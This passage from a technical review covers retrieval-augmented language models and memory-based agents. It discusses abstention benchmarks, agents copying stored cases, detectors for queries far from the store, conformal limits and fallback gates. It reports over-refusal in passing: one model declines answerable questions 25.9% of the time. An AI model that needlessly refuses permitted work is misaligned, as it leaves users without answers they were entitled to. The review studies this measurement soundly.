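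Those models might still have known some of the answers. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tried to rule this out in *DeclineCraft* with questions about the video game *Minecraft*. Their store contained the game's wiki as of March 2025. It had the answers to 700 questions, and another 300 concerned features that the wiki first covered after that date. They also checked the models' published training dates and tested whether the models could answer without the store.

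They tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Setup | Admitted not knowing, when the answer was unavailable | Accuracy, when the store had the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

A single search helped the models recognise when they did not know an answer. One question was about how much protection copper horse armour gives, which the game added after the cut-off. Given five passages from the store, Gemma 4 31B replied that they covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, whereas Llama 3.3 70B, answering without retrieval, invented a figure.

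Further searches undid part of this benefit and hardly improved accuracy on the other questions. For example, GPT-OSS 120B first declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching again it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes, a different creature. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also made the models less likely to decline to answer, as did rewriting the query and reranking the results. When the stored text doesn't contain the answer, a more thorough search can do harm by supplying more passages that look relevant.

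Some models denied that the item existed. Qwen3 32B said copper horse armour was not a recognised item and so would give no protection. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure, because neither the store nor the model's training could justify the claim. Without retrieval, step-by-step reasoning made 8 of the 13 models less likely to admit not knowing. In many cases where they had admitted it, they now denied that the item existed.

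Larger models tended to be more accurate on the answerable questions, but Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size or release date and how often it abstained on the unanswerable ones. Twenty of the 27 models had open weights, so this result may not extend to the strongest closed models. The questions also cover only one game, and later training data could contain the answers.

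A high abstention rate can mean that a model declines answerable questions. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 was notably good at declining when the evidence was insufficient or contradictory, but also had the highest rate of needless abstention, 25.9%, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5. A test should therefore mix answerable and unanswerable questions, as *DeclineCraft* does, and report both how often a model wrongly declines and how often it wrongly answers.

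Telling a model to abstain also works better for some failures than for others. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites experiments by Setiawan in which small models followed such an instruction well when evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading. The paper's own results are consistent with this. A model asked about dentists may notice if it receives the rules for bakeries, but if it receives an outdated rule for dentists, the passage may show no sign of the error.

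## Testing agents that reuse past cases

A retrieved passage that misleads a language model usually causes one wrong answer. An agent that retrieves the record of a past task may take dozens of actions based on it, then store a record of the new task for use in later tasks. Its errors can therefore spread within a task and from one task to the next.

### Store, retrieve, imitate

The agent follows the retrieve, reuse and retain steps of case-based reasoning. It retrieves the records of the most similar past tasks, such as the code it wrote or the actions it took, and adds them to the language model's input as worked examples. It may store the record of the new task afterwards.

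Suppose the bank has an agent that processes loan applications. One stored record omits the credit register check because the firm was already a customer. The agent retrieves this record for a similar firm that is new to the bank, skips the check, and bases every later step on incomplete information. If the bank stores the result, the agent will have two bad examples instead of one to retrieve for the next similar application.

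*The Compliance Trap* (2026) measured how much agents are harmed during a task by memories that conflict with what the task requires. It used WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites. When an agent's first action followed the conflicting memory, the agent completed 17% to 31% of the tasks, depending on the model, compared with 23% to 49% of the same tasks without memory. With two of the models, most runs left, within 14 steps, the path they would have taken without memory. Of the runs that left, 27% to 42% returned to that path within the same 14 steps if the memory was helpful, but only 7% to 15% did if it conflicted with the task.

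A record can also be close to the task at the start and far from it later. *REM* (2026), a paper on coding agents, argues that the value of a recalled experience depends on the agent's state when it receives the experience. A distance computed once, from the task description, does not reflect such changes.

### Agents copy what they retrieve

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents that used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. One wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path in 2,000 driving scenes, and the third identified the type of attack in 1,200 samples of network traffic. The agents started with 100 to 180 stored examples and retrieved one to four per task.

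The researchers compared several rules for adding records. Under the strictest, they added a record only if its result matched the correct answer or, in the driving task, came close enough to it. This check stood in for human review. They also tried deleting a record once an agent had retrieved it about five times, if the average score on those tasks was too low. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

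| Records added | Unhelpful records deleted | Hospital | Driving | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | No | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a language model approved | No | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those a language model approved | Yes | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Those that matched the correct answer | No | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Those that matched the correct answer | Yes | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

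Storing everything made all three agents worse than leaving the original store unchanged, though the difference for network attacks was tiny. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to "experience following", meaning that the more a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output.

For the hospital agent, the researchers measured input similarity as the highest cosine similarity between the new question and any retrieved question. They measured output similarity by using a code plagiarism detector to compare the agent's code with the code in that nearest record. Both similarities rose together as the stores grew, and the other two agents showed the same pattern. However, the researchers plotted running averages over the whole sequence of tasks, and two averages that both rise as a store grows will correlate even if similarity has no effect on any single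 task. The driving agent's result is also harder to interpret because the paper's appendix describes its output similarity as closeness to the correct path, which would measure accuracy instead of copying.

A test with the driving agent provides better evidence that stored errors matter. The agent retrieved the same records, but each showed the correct path instead of the agent's own earlier output. At first, this raised its success rate under every rule for adding records. The advantage then grew when the agent stored everything or relied on a language model's approval, as expected if stored errors lead to new ones. Under the strict rule, the advantage shrank and eventually disappeared.

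A similar record is useful only if its content is right. In the driving task, when the agents retrieved very similar scenes, the one with strictly checked records did well and those with unchecked records did much worse. If a store is full of mistakes, accuracy might not fall at all as inputs get farther from the stored records, because the agent would copy the nearest records most faithfully.

Xiong and colleagues describe a second problem, misaligned experience replay, in which a record's input resembles the new task but the agent's output does not resemble the record's output. They regard such records as poor examples that leave the agent to rely on its own reasoning. Low output similarity does not prove that the agent failed, since it may have been right to depart from the record. But the records that the deletion rule removed from the hospital agent's store had about the same input similarity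 as those it kept and much lower output similarity, so input distance could not have identified them.

Deletion helped all three agents when the scores were based on correct answers. When the scores came from a language model's judgement, deletion helped one agent slightly and harmed the other two, probably because the model's mistakes removed good records. With strict scores, the hospital agent reached 42.9% with 248 records after the researchers also deleted records it rarely retrieved, compared with 38.9% with 1,012 records and no deletion.

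Xiong and colleagues also sorted the hospital and driving tasks into three groups by similarity and ran one group after another. The agents performed about as well as they did with the tasks in mixed order. But they could add records from each new group, so the new tasks did not stay far from the stored records for long. The study also did not test agents without memory, so it can't show whether distant records are better than none.

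### Distant cases that still helped

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) did include that condition in *AgentAuditor*. Their system reads a record of another agent's actions and judges whether they were safe. For the R-Judge benchmark, it stores 24 typical records, each with the correct verdict and a step-by-step explanation of it. The system retrieves three of these for each query and gives them to a language model, in this test Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

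Luo and colleagues simulated a new domain by using the R-Judge cases to judge records from ASSEBench, a benchmark with separate sets for accidental harm (safety) and deliberate attacks (security). The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test set | No cases | Cases from R-Judge | Cases from the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 67.8 | 86.1 | 90.9 |
| Security | 72.3 | 85.1 | 93.2 |

The cases from the other benchmark gave about four fifths of the full improvement on safety and three fifths on security. But those cases may not have been very distant from the test records, because ASSEBench draws partly on an earlier benchmark that reused material from R-Judge. Luo and colleagues did not measure how similar the records were.

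A second test used only R-Judge and varied which three cases the model received. Accuracy was 96.1% with the three best matches, 91.3% with those ranked fourth to sixth, 82.8% with random cases and 81.2% with none. The cases ranked fourth to sixth were still in the best-matching quarter of the store, so they test moderate distance. The difference between random cases and none is about nine records and could be chance. Accuracy fell to 72.0% when the model received all 24 cases.

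Wrong verdicts reduced accuracy more than moderate distance did. When Luo and colleagues reversed the verdicts of six of the 24 cases, accuracy with the best matches fell to 83.3%. When they reversed half the verdicts, the system did worse than it did without memory.

Memento, the agent with a case bank of past plans and their outcomes, also benefited from cases from outside the test sets. Zhou and colleagues filled its bank with tasks from four sets of factual questions and tested it on three others with different styles of question. Retrieving four cases per question raised its scores by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points. All seven sets require much the same work: breaking a question into parts, searching the web and combining the results. A plan for one question could therefore help with another on an unrelated subject.

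Cases beyond the first made little difference. Averaged over all seven sets, Memento scored 72.2% with no cases, 77.9% with one, 78.5% with four and 78.1% with 32. A single case may help mainly by showing the agent what a good plan looks like, and a random case might do that just as well. Zhou and colleagues report no test with random cases. In another of their experiments, where the agent went through five rounds of learning, retrieving cases by similarity helped much less, adding 1.2 points in the first round and 0.4 in the last.

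### Successful cases that did harm

*When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating or cleaning an object. For each of 134 tasks, the agent received the ten most relevant records from a store of 252 successful ones. Although the records were close to the task and came from past successes, the success rate fell from 72.4% to 20.1% with a 14-billion-parameter model and from 87.3% to 69.4% with a 72-billion-parameter one.

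The records came from an earlier setup in which some commands were worded differently. To check whether this caused the harm, Li and colleagues changed only the 19 lines, out of 877, that contained outdated commands. Success rose to 82.1% with the smaller model and 88.1% with the larger one. Shortening the original records to about an eighth of their length helped less, raising success to 23.1% with the smaller model and 80.6% with the larger. Fresh records with current commands raised the smaller model's success to 79.9%.

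The stored tasks were close in subject but differed in the commands the agent could use, which the search did not compare. In the household test, a developer who measured only the distance between task descriptions would have missed the danger. Having a language model pick the records does not always solve this. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), which gave coding agents memories from other domains, retrieved 20 candidates per task and asked a model to choose the three most helpful. This worked less well than taking the nearest by embedding, even though similarity is a poor guide to usefulness in some tasks, as with the robot demonstrations.

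Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied agents that also store general rules derived from their records. A wrong rule can lead to wrong actions, which the agent stores as a new record. The agent may then derive the same rule again from that record, and deleting the rule does not delete the records it influenced.

The experiments covered three models on ALFWorld, a shopping simulation and a set of science tasks, nine combinations in all. After ten rounds of learning, average success on held-out tasks was 53.5% with stored records alone, 49.0% with rules alone and 49.3% with both. An agent without memory averaged 40.6%. The paper's title is therefore somewhat misleading. Agents did worse with both rules and records than with records alone in seven of the nine combinations, but records alone beat no memory in all nine.

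Wang and colleagues also compared storing the rules with discarding them after each task. Storing them lowered ALFWorld success from 54.7% to 26.7% with the weakest model and from 96.0% to 92.7% with a stronger one. This is good evidence that stored rules can hurt performance. The evidence that errors return through new records is weaker because it consists of associations between earlier and later rules.

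The studies differ in more than distance.

| Study | Task | Memory | Distance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | One verdict, safe or unsafe | Checked verdicts with explanations | Another benchmark | Large gain |
| Zhou and colleagues | Web research | Plans marked as successes or failures | Other question sets | Moderate gain |
| Li and colleagues | Household tasks of up to 30 steps | Full action records with some outdated commands | Similar tasks | Large loss |
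| Wang and colleagues | Household, shopping and science tasks | The agent's own records, with or without rules | Same benchmarks | Gain from records, smaller with rules |

The two studies with more distant cases found gains, and the worst loss came from household records of similar tasks. Distance may still be harmful, because the distant cases had reliable labels and supplied a way of reasoning or planning that carries over between subjects. The agent could copy exact commands from the household records, but the simulation no longer accepted them.

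The same method can help in one study and harm in another, even on the same benchmark. Li and colleagues found that ExpeL, which stores lessons from past attempts, lowered the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld from 72.4% to 15.7%. In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that it raised the same model's success rate from 46.3% to 62.7%. The two teams' agents performed very differently even without memory, so details of the setup matter. A developer can't rely on published results to predict whether memory will help a particular agent.

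### A test with four kinds of memory

None of these studies compares near, far and random memories with no memory for an agent that carries out long tasks. The second AgentAuditor test comes closest, but its system gives a single verdict. A developer can extend the design by running the same agent on the same tasks under four conditions:

1. No memory. The agent receives only the task.
2. Near memory. It receives the nearest records in the full store.
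3. Far memory. The developer removes all records within a chosen distance of the task, or all those from the same family of tasks, and the agent receives the nearest of the rest.
4. Random memory. It receives records drawn from the full store without regard to the task.

The last three conditions should use the same number of records, of similar length and in the same format. The developer should check that the stored results are correct and the commands are current, because a fault in the records could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of distance. The store should also stay fixed during the test, as it did in the evaluations by Wang and colleagues, so that one task can't change the memory available for the next.

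Comparing random memory with no memory shows the effect of having any examples, including the effect of a longer input. In the AgentAuditor test, this difference was 1.6 percentage points. Comparing far with random memory shows whether the search still finds something useful when no close record exists (a difference of 8.5 points), and comparing near with far memory shows what the close records add (4.8 points). The developer should also report the actual distances, because even random records may be fairly close in a store that covers a narrow range of cases.

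As with retrieved text, the average hides how many successes the memory spoils. Li and colleagues count a harm when the agent succeeds without memory but fails with it, and a rescue when the reverse happens. Two rates follow from these counts:

harm rate = harms / tasks solved without memory

rescue rate = rescues / tasks failed without memory

With the outdated records, another model, GPT-5.4-mini, solved 80 of the 134 tasks, down from 105 without memory. It failed 38 of the 105 tasks it had solved without memory, a harm rate of 36%, and solved 13 of the 29 it had failed, a rescue rate of 45%. Total success fell despite the higher rescue rate because, without memory, the model had solved far more tasks than it had failed. At the same two rates, an agent that solved only 30% of tasks without memory would improve to about 50%. A developer who upgrades to a stronger model should therefore repeat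 the test, since a memory that used to help may now do harm.

An agent can succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, so some harms and rescues would occur even if the memory had no effect. Running the no-memory condition twice shows how many results change by chance. Chance alone should produce about as many harms as rescues, and it would produce a split as uneven as GPT-5.4-mini's 38 to 13 less than once in a thousand tests.

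The developer should also record whether the agent used the memory. Far memory may appear harmless only because the agent ignored it. In the hardest tasks of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved text contained the correct, up-to-date value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Yin and colleagues use a check that takes little compute. They replay a single decision with and without one memory and compare the probabilities of the possible actions. Most of the 2,785 memories they tested this way hardly changed the type of action the agent preferred, but some of the others made a bad action more likely.

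Logs from ordinary use can't replace the four conditions, because the tasks with similar stored records may also be the easiest. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) calls this explicit confounding when the factor that causes both, such as customer type, is visible in the data.

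## Detecting inputs that are too far while the system runs

Developers can measure how error grows with distance on labelled queries, but a system in use has to answer unlabelled ones. A nearest-neighbour search always returns the closest stored items and gives no warning when they are too far from the query. The system therefore needs a gate, a rule for deciding before it answers whether to trust retrieval for that query.

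The simplest gate is a minimum similarity between the query and its nearest stored item, but this minimum has to be set for each store and embedding model because typical similarity scores differ between them. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) used a minimum cosine similarity of 0.55 for the embedding model MiniLM, about the median similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour. Under another model, gte-base, randomly paired queries averaged above 0.55, so almost any pair would have passed. The equivalent minimum for gte-base was 0.85.

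### Comparing a query with answerable questions

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Know What You Are Talking About?*, turn this comparison into a statistical test:

1. Collect reference questions that the store can answer.
2. Give each one a distance score, such as minus its similarity to the closest passage.
3. Compute the same score for the new query.
4. Calculate the p-value, which is roughly the share of reference questions that lie farther from the store than the new query does.
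5. Flag the query if the p-value is at or below a chosen level, such as 0.05.

With n reference questions, the formula is:

p = number of reference questions with a higher distance score / (n + 1)

Suppose the bank has 999 questions that its policy documents answer. If 20 of them are farther from the documents than a new query, p is 20/1,000 = 0.02, and a gate set at the 5% level flags the query. This gate will wrongly flag about 5% of answerable questions, provided they resemble the reference questions. The level does not determine how many unanswerable questions get through.

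Li and colleagues tested seven distance scores on two stores of medical text, one of 18 textbooks and one of abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For each store, they treated one set of questions written from its text as answerable and several other sets as unanswerable. The table gives the AUROC for the similarity to the closest passage (0.5 is chance).

| Questions treated as unanswerable | Textbooks | PubMed abstracts |
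|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| General knowledge (TruthfulQA) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Indian medical entrance exams | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Biomedical research (BioASQ) | 0.97 | 0.66 |

The test identifies questions on another subject almost perfectly, but it does much less well on questions from the same field. The labels also apply to whole question sets rather than to individual questions. PubMed may well contain the answers to many of the biomedical research questions, in which case placing them close to the store was correct. Some of the test's high scores could also come from a difference in the style of the questions.

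Five general-purpose outlier detectors did worse on every set they were tested on. The best reached an AUROC of 0.76 on the common-sense questions with the textbooks. Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to rate how relevant the retrieved passages were. Its ratings were no better than chance on the common-sense questions and ranked one set of research questions mostly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.21. GPT-4 is long outdated, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

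A new system often has no record of answerable questions, so Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write questions and answers from the stored passages and used these as the reference. On PubMed, the resulting gate caught 99.6% of the general-knowledge questions, the same as with real reference questions. On the textbooks, the synthetic questions gave a looser limit, which made almost no difference for such distant questions but would probably let more of the nearer ones through. The 5% false-alarm rate no longer holds exactly, because real users may not ask the kind of questions a language model writes.

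An embedding that is good at retrieval can be poor at detection. Of six search methods, MedCPT, which was trained on PubMed searches, led to the most accurate answers on medical exam questions but was the worst at detecting unanswerable ones. Retrieval only has to rank passages correctly for one query, whereas detection needs scores that can be compared across queries. A developer should test the embedding separately for detection, and can use a different one for that purpose if necessary.

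### Projecting queries onto the store's main directions

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2026) first reduce the embeddings to a few informative numbers. They use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the stored documents differ most. Of the top 200, they keep either those with the most variation or those that best separate relevant from irrelevant training queries. They then describe each query only by its position along the directions they kept.

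The simplest detector draws a ball around a new query's position and takes a majority vote among the labelled training queries inside. If the ball is empty, the detector flags the query. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also trained standard classifiers on the positions of the training queries. Unlike the p-value test, these detectors need examples of irrelevant queries, and they may do badly if the irrelevant queries they meet in use differ from those examples.

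The tests covered 16 domains, including a chatbot on COVID-19 vaccines and a store of expert answers on substance use. In the first four columns of results below, half the queries belonged to the domain and half came from other domains. For the last column, the researchers hand-labelled 201 messages from a real attack on the vaccine chatbot by users of the forum 4chan. The figures are percentages of queries classified correctly.

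| Detector | Numbers per query | COVID-19 | Substance use | StackExchange | MS MARCO | 4chan attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 13 | 98.5 | 94.4 | 91.3 | 87.6 | 76.1 |
| Support vector machine | 136 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 96.3 | 93.5 | 60.7 |
| kNN distance, no projection | 768 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 95.8 | 93.5 | 70.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance, no projection | 768 | 99.0 | 80.0 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 76.1 |

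Plain kNN distance did about as well as the best projected classifier on ordinary queries. Projection saves computation, but kNN took only 27 millionths of a second per query, compared with 18 for the ball, so the saving matters little unless the store is very large. A more useful advantage of projection is that developers can inspect the directions. One direction for the vaccine chatbot picked out questions about vaccine eligibility.

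None of the detectors handled the attack well. Three quite different methods all scored 76.6%, which is probably what a detector would score by flagging every message. The best method reached only 77.1%.

The researchers also compared one of their classifiers with GPT-4o as the gate, using 150 vaccine questions and 150 messages from the attack. The classifier flagged 48 of the attack messages and wrongly refused 16 vaccine questions, while GPT-4o flagged 89 and wrongly refused 24. GPT-4o was the better detector overall, but it took about three seconds per query and added the cost of another model call. Some of the attack messages that both let through may have been answerable, since the researchers found answerable ones elsewhere in the attack data.

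Failing to detect an irrelevant query did limited harm on this chatbot. People rated the relevance of its answers at 4.71 out of 5 for vaccine questions and 4.37 for attack messages, and their ratings of correctness did not differ significantly. On substance use, relevance fell further, from 3.03 to 2.31.

### Where to set the limit

Every detector produces a score, and the developer has to decide how far is too far. Three quantities describe the result of a given limit:

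coverage = queries answered / all queries

selective error = wrong answers / queries answered

good queries refused = refused queries the system would have got right / all queries it would have got right

To measure them, the developer runs the system on labelled queries with the gate switched off, then works out which answers each limit would have blocked. This table gives invented figures for 1,000 labelled queries to the bank's system.

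| Distance limit | Answered | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective error | Good queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 750 | 690 | 60 | 75% | 8% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 500 | 485 | 15 | 50% | 3% | 39% |

The stricter limit of 0.2 cuts the selective error from 8% to 3%, but it also refuses 315 of the 800 good queries instead of 110. Loosening the limit to 0.4 adds 205 right answers and 45 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer harms the bank less than about 4.6 times as much as a right one helps it (205/45). This is probably true for questions about opening hours, but may not be for those about lending limits.

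The labelled queries must include near and far queries in about the same proportions as the queries the system receives. A semantic cache can collect such labels as it runs. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) points out that whenever the cache passes a query to the language model, the new answer shows whether the stored one would have been correct. There is no such check on the queries the cache answers from its store.

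A similarity limit that works for one task can fail on another, even with the same method. *RAD* (2026) uses retrieval in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded attempts without practising. The agent looks for recorded states whose similarity to its current state exceeds the limit, chooses one that led to a high reward and plans a route towards it. If no state passes, it plans without retrieval. The table gives scores (higher is better) for one version of the method at four limits and for the underlying planner alone.

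| Task | Limit 0.6 | Limit 0.7 | Limit 0.8 | Limit 0.9 | Planner without retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ant maze | 60.7 | 50.0 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Kitchen tasks | 0.0 | 2.5 | 60.0 | 72.7 | 73.6 |
| Medium 2D maze | 52.0 | 59.0 | 78.3 | 60.1 | 32.2 |
| Hopping robot | 100.4 | 100.3 | 100.2 | 96.5 | 96.6 |

The best limit was 0.8 in both mazes and 0.9 in the kitchen, while the hopping robot did about equally well at any limit up to 0.8. A loose limit greatly hurt performance in the kitchen, where even the best limit did no better than the planner alone. In the 2D maze, retrieval helped at every limit. Small differences may be chance, since the main results for the two mazes have standard errors of about 4 and 10 points. The main results also match those at the best limit for each task, so they may slightly overstate performance. As with a distance measure, the developer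 should confirm the chosen limit on separate queries.

### Keeping the average error below a target

Conformal risk control replaces the choice between a few limits with a rule that comes with a guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from a loss for each query. For a gate, the loss can be 1 if the system answers wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or refuses. With n labelled queries and a target α, the developer chooses the loosest limit that satisfies:

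(wrong answers at this limit and every stricter one, at most, + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Loosening the limit can only add wrong answers, so in practice the developer counts them at each limit. The extra 1 allows for the worst case, in which the next query gets a wrong answer.

In the invented example, a target of 5% allows at most 49 wrong answers, because (49 + 1)/1,001 is just under 5%. A limit of 0.4 gives 60 wrong answers, which is too many, and a limit of 0.2 gives 15, so the selected limit lies between them. With that limit, at most 5% of future queries will get a wrong answer on average.

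The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every order in which the labelled queries and the next one could arrive is equally likely. The next query is then no more likely to cause a wrong answer than any of the others. The method needs no assumption about how error depends on distance. It works even with a poor distance score, although the gate may then have to refuse nearly every query.

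The 5% is a share of all queries, including those the system refuses. If the selected limit lets the system answer 700 of the 1,000 queries with 49 wrong, the selective error is 7%. The basic method cannot use selective error instead, because it requires a loss that never falls as the limit loosens, and selective error can fall if the newly admitted queries are mostly easy. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the loss can fall, its average can exceed the target by almost any amount.

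The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible sets of labelled queries. In one of their experiments, a program marked growths in images of the gut, with a target of missing at most 10% of each growth on average. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, it missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it must have missed more than 10% in many single divisions. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each kind of query separately, so the bank could meet its 5% target while giving wrong answers to most of the few dentists who ask.

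### When the queries change

Exchangeability fails when users start asking about new subjects or the search gets worse. In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) simulated worsening retrieval using SQuAD, a set of questions that each come with a passage containing the answer. They calibrated several gates, then added more distracting passages and made the right one harder to find. A run counted as a failure if the system accepted an answer without a supporting passage, and the target failure rate was 8%.

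After the change, a gate that scored only the final answer accepted failures in 31.7% of runs. A gate that scored the retrieval step accepted them in only 0.1%, but it intervened in 74.4% of runs, compared with 45.1% for the first gate. Some of the extra failures the first gate accepted may be due to its choice of score rather than the change, because an answer can be fluent even when the search failed. Scoring the whole run brought accepted failures close to zero, with interventions in 68.4% of runs. Adding a correction for drift made almost no difference here.

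That correction gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones. It limits the failure rate to the target plus an allowance that grows with the difference between old and new runs. In another simulation, the estimated allowance had a median of 67.5 percentage points, while the actual failure rate was 0.3%. The resulting upper limit of about 75% is useless as a guarantee, but Opoku and Banahene intend the allowance mainly as a warning that the calibration data no longer fit the current runs.

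Calibration can also fail because the new cases are harder. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, used a related method to flag citations that do not support a claim. Whether the limit still worked in a new setting depended on how difficult the bad citations used for calibration were, so they advise recalculating it with bad citations from the new setting. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) likewise found that filters for false claims became less reliable when the calibration claims came from a different source than the test claims.

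A developer needs to know when to recalibrate, and a batch of recent queries can reveal a change that no single query would. Li and colleagues compare the distance scores of a recent batch with those of the reference questions, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible score, the test calculates the share of each group at or below it, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. With n reference questions and m recent queries, the difference indicates a change at level α if it exceeds:

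√(−ln(α/2) × (n + m) / (2nm))

At the 5% level, this is 0.27 for two groups of 50 and 0.06 for two groups of 1,000. With groups of 50 and the medical textbooks as the store, the test always detected a change when 30% of the recent queries were common-sense questions. For medical questions from MMLU, the share had to be at least 60%. The bank could run the test every month and label a new sample of queries when it detects a change. But if the bank changes its lending rules and customers keep asking the same questions, the scores stay the same and the test does not detect the change.

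### Close matches that are wrong

The main weakness of all distance detectors is that they can admit a query with a misleading neighbour, a stored example that is similar to the query but has the wrong answer for it. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) argues that no distance limit can solve this. If a stored answer is right for one query and wrong for another that is at least as similar to the stored question, any limit loose enough to admit the first query also admits the second. A stricter limit can exclude both, but then the system loses a correct answer to the first query.

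Such pairs are common. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) cites tests of the vCache cache in which the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlapped heavily. Even an exact match can be wrong if the store contains an error. If a cache stores "the Matterhorn" as the answer to "Which mountain is the highest in the Alps?", a user who asks exactly that question will get the wrong answer even though the distance is zero.

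In *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the problem with 209 questions about tables. For each question, they made several near-copies of the right table that lacked the information needed to answer it. In one illustration, the question is which supplier had deliveries more than two weeks overdue in the third quarter of 2023. The right table scores 0.88 for similarity, but a table covering other periods scores 0.89, apparently because it contains the figure "14 days".

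The best embedding model ranked a table from the right group first for 67.0% of the questions, but the right table for only 18.2%. Near-copies made for a test could exaggerate the problem, so the researchers also used naturally occurring tables. On those tables, one model found the right group for 94.8% of the questions and the right table for 14.3%. A distance gate would have passed most of these searches, because the retrieved tables were close to the questions.

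Detecting such errors requires checking what the retrieved item says. When Tian and colleagues added a step that judged whether each table could answer the question, the right table ranked first for 57.4% of the questions, up from 18.2%. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that with these checks, as with distance scores, a stricter threshold cannot make up for an unreliable score.

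## Answering inputs that are too far

When a gate flags a query as too far from the stored examples, the system can decline to answer, switch to a learned model, or adapt the answer of a stored case. The developer can also add cases to the store, which helps with similar queries later.

### Declining to answer

A system can abstain without knowing anything about the region where the query lies. If the bank's program passes the satellite operator's application to a loan officer, it avoids making a recommendation based on cafés. The answers the system still gives also tend to be more accurate. *Predicting materials properties without crystal structure* (2020) describes a model that estimates its own uncertainty. The model's average error fell steadily as the researchers discarded more of its least confident predictions.

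Abstention is a poor choice when the refusals cost more than the errors they prevent. If a person would answer every refused query correctly, the system should answer by itself only when:

error rate × cost of an error < cost of asking a person

If a loan officer's review costs €50 and a wrong recommendation costs the bank €1,000 on average, the program should answer only where its error rate is below 5%. If a wrong recommendation costs €100, the limit is 50%. The error rate must come from labelled queries at a similar distance from the stored examples, because the average over all queries usually understates the error rate for distant ones.

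People also make mistakes, and a bank that has never financed a satellite may have no one who can judge the application. The developer can account for these mistakes by subtracting the person's error rate from the system's before multiplying.

### Falling back on a learned model

A learned model can answer without close examples, and a gate can decide for each query whether to use it. A kNN-LM lacks such a gate because its mixing weight λ is fixed. Biau and Boyer (2026), in *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*, let λ depend on the query x:

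p(y | x) = λ(x) × p_retrieval(y | x) + (1 − λ(x)) × p_model(y | x)

In the simplest version, λ is either 1 (retrieval) or 0 (the learned model). To choose between them, the gate first computes a trust weight from the distances to the k nearest examples:

w(x) = (e^(−d₁²) + e^(−d₂²) + … + e^(−dₖ²)) / k

The trust weight is close to 1 when the neighbours are close and approaches 0 as they get farther away. The gate then uses retrieval if:

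retrieval's cost + ζ × (1 − w(x)) < model's cost

When only one answer is right, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to that answer. ζ sets how heavily distance counts. In this invented example, retrieval gives the right answer a probability of 67% for both queries, the model gives it 41%, and ζ is 1.16.

| | Near query | Far query |
|---|---|---|
| Distances to three neighbours | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 |
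| Trust weight | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Penalty for distance | 0.05 | 1.01 |
| Retrieval's cost plus penalty | 0.45 | 1.41 |
| Model's cost | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Choice | Retrieval | Learned model |

The gate rejects the better prediction for the far query, because in this example retrieval is as good there as for the near query. If the two losses were known exactly, the penalty could only make the predictions worse. But the losses depend on the true probability of each answer, which is unknown when the system is in use, so the developer has to estimate them from labelled queries. If most of those queries are close to the store, the estimates will make retrieval look too good on far queries, and the penalty can correct for this.

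Biau and Boyer tested the gate on small images of handwritten digits. The store held 1,006 correctly labelled images, and the learned model was a logistic regression trained on the same images with 30% of the labels replaced at random. Of 540 test images, the gated system classified 95.4% correctly, retrieval alone 94.4% (about five fewer images), and the model alone 93.3%.

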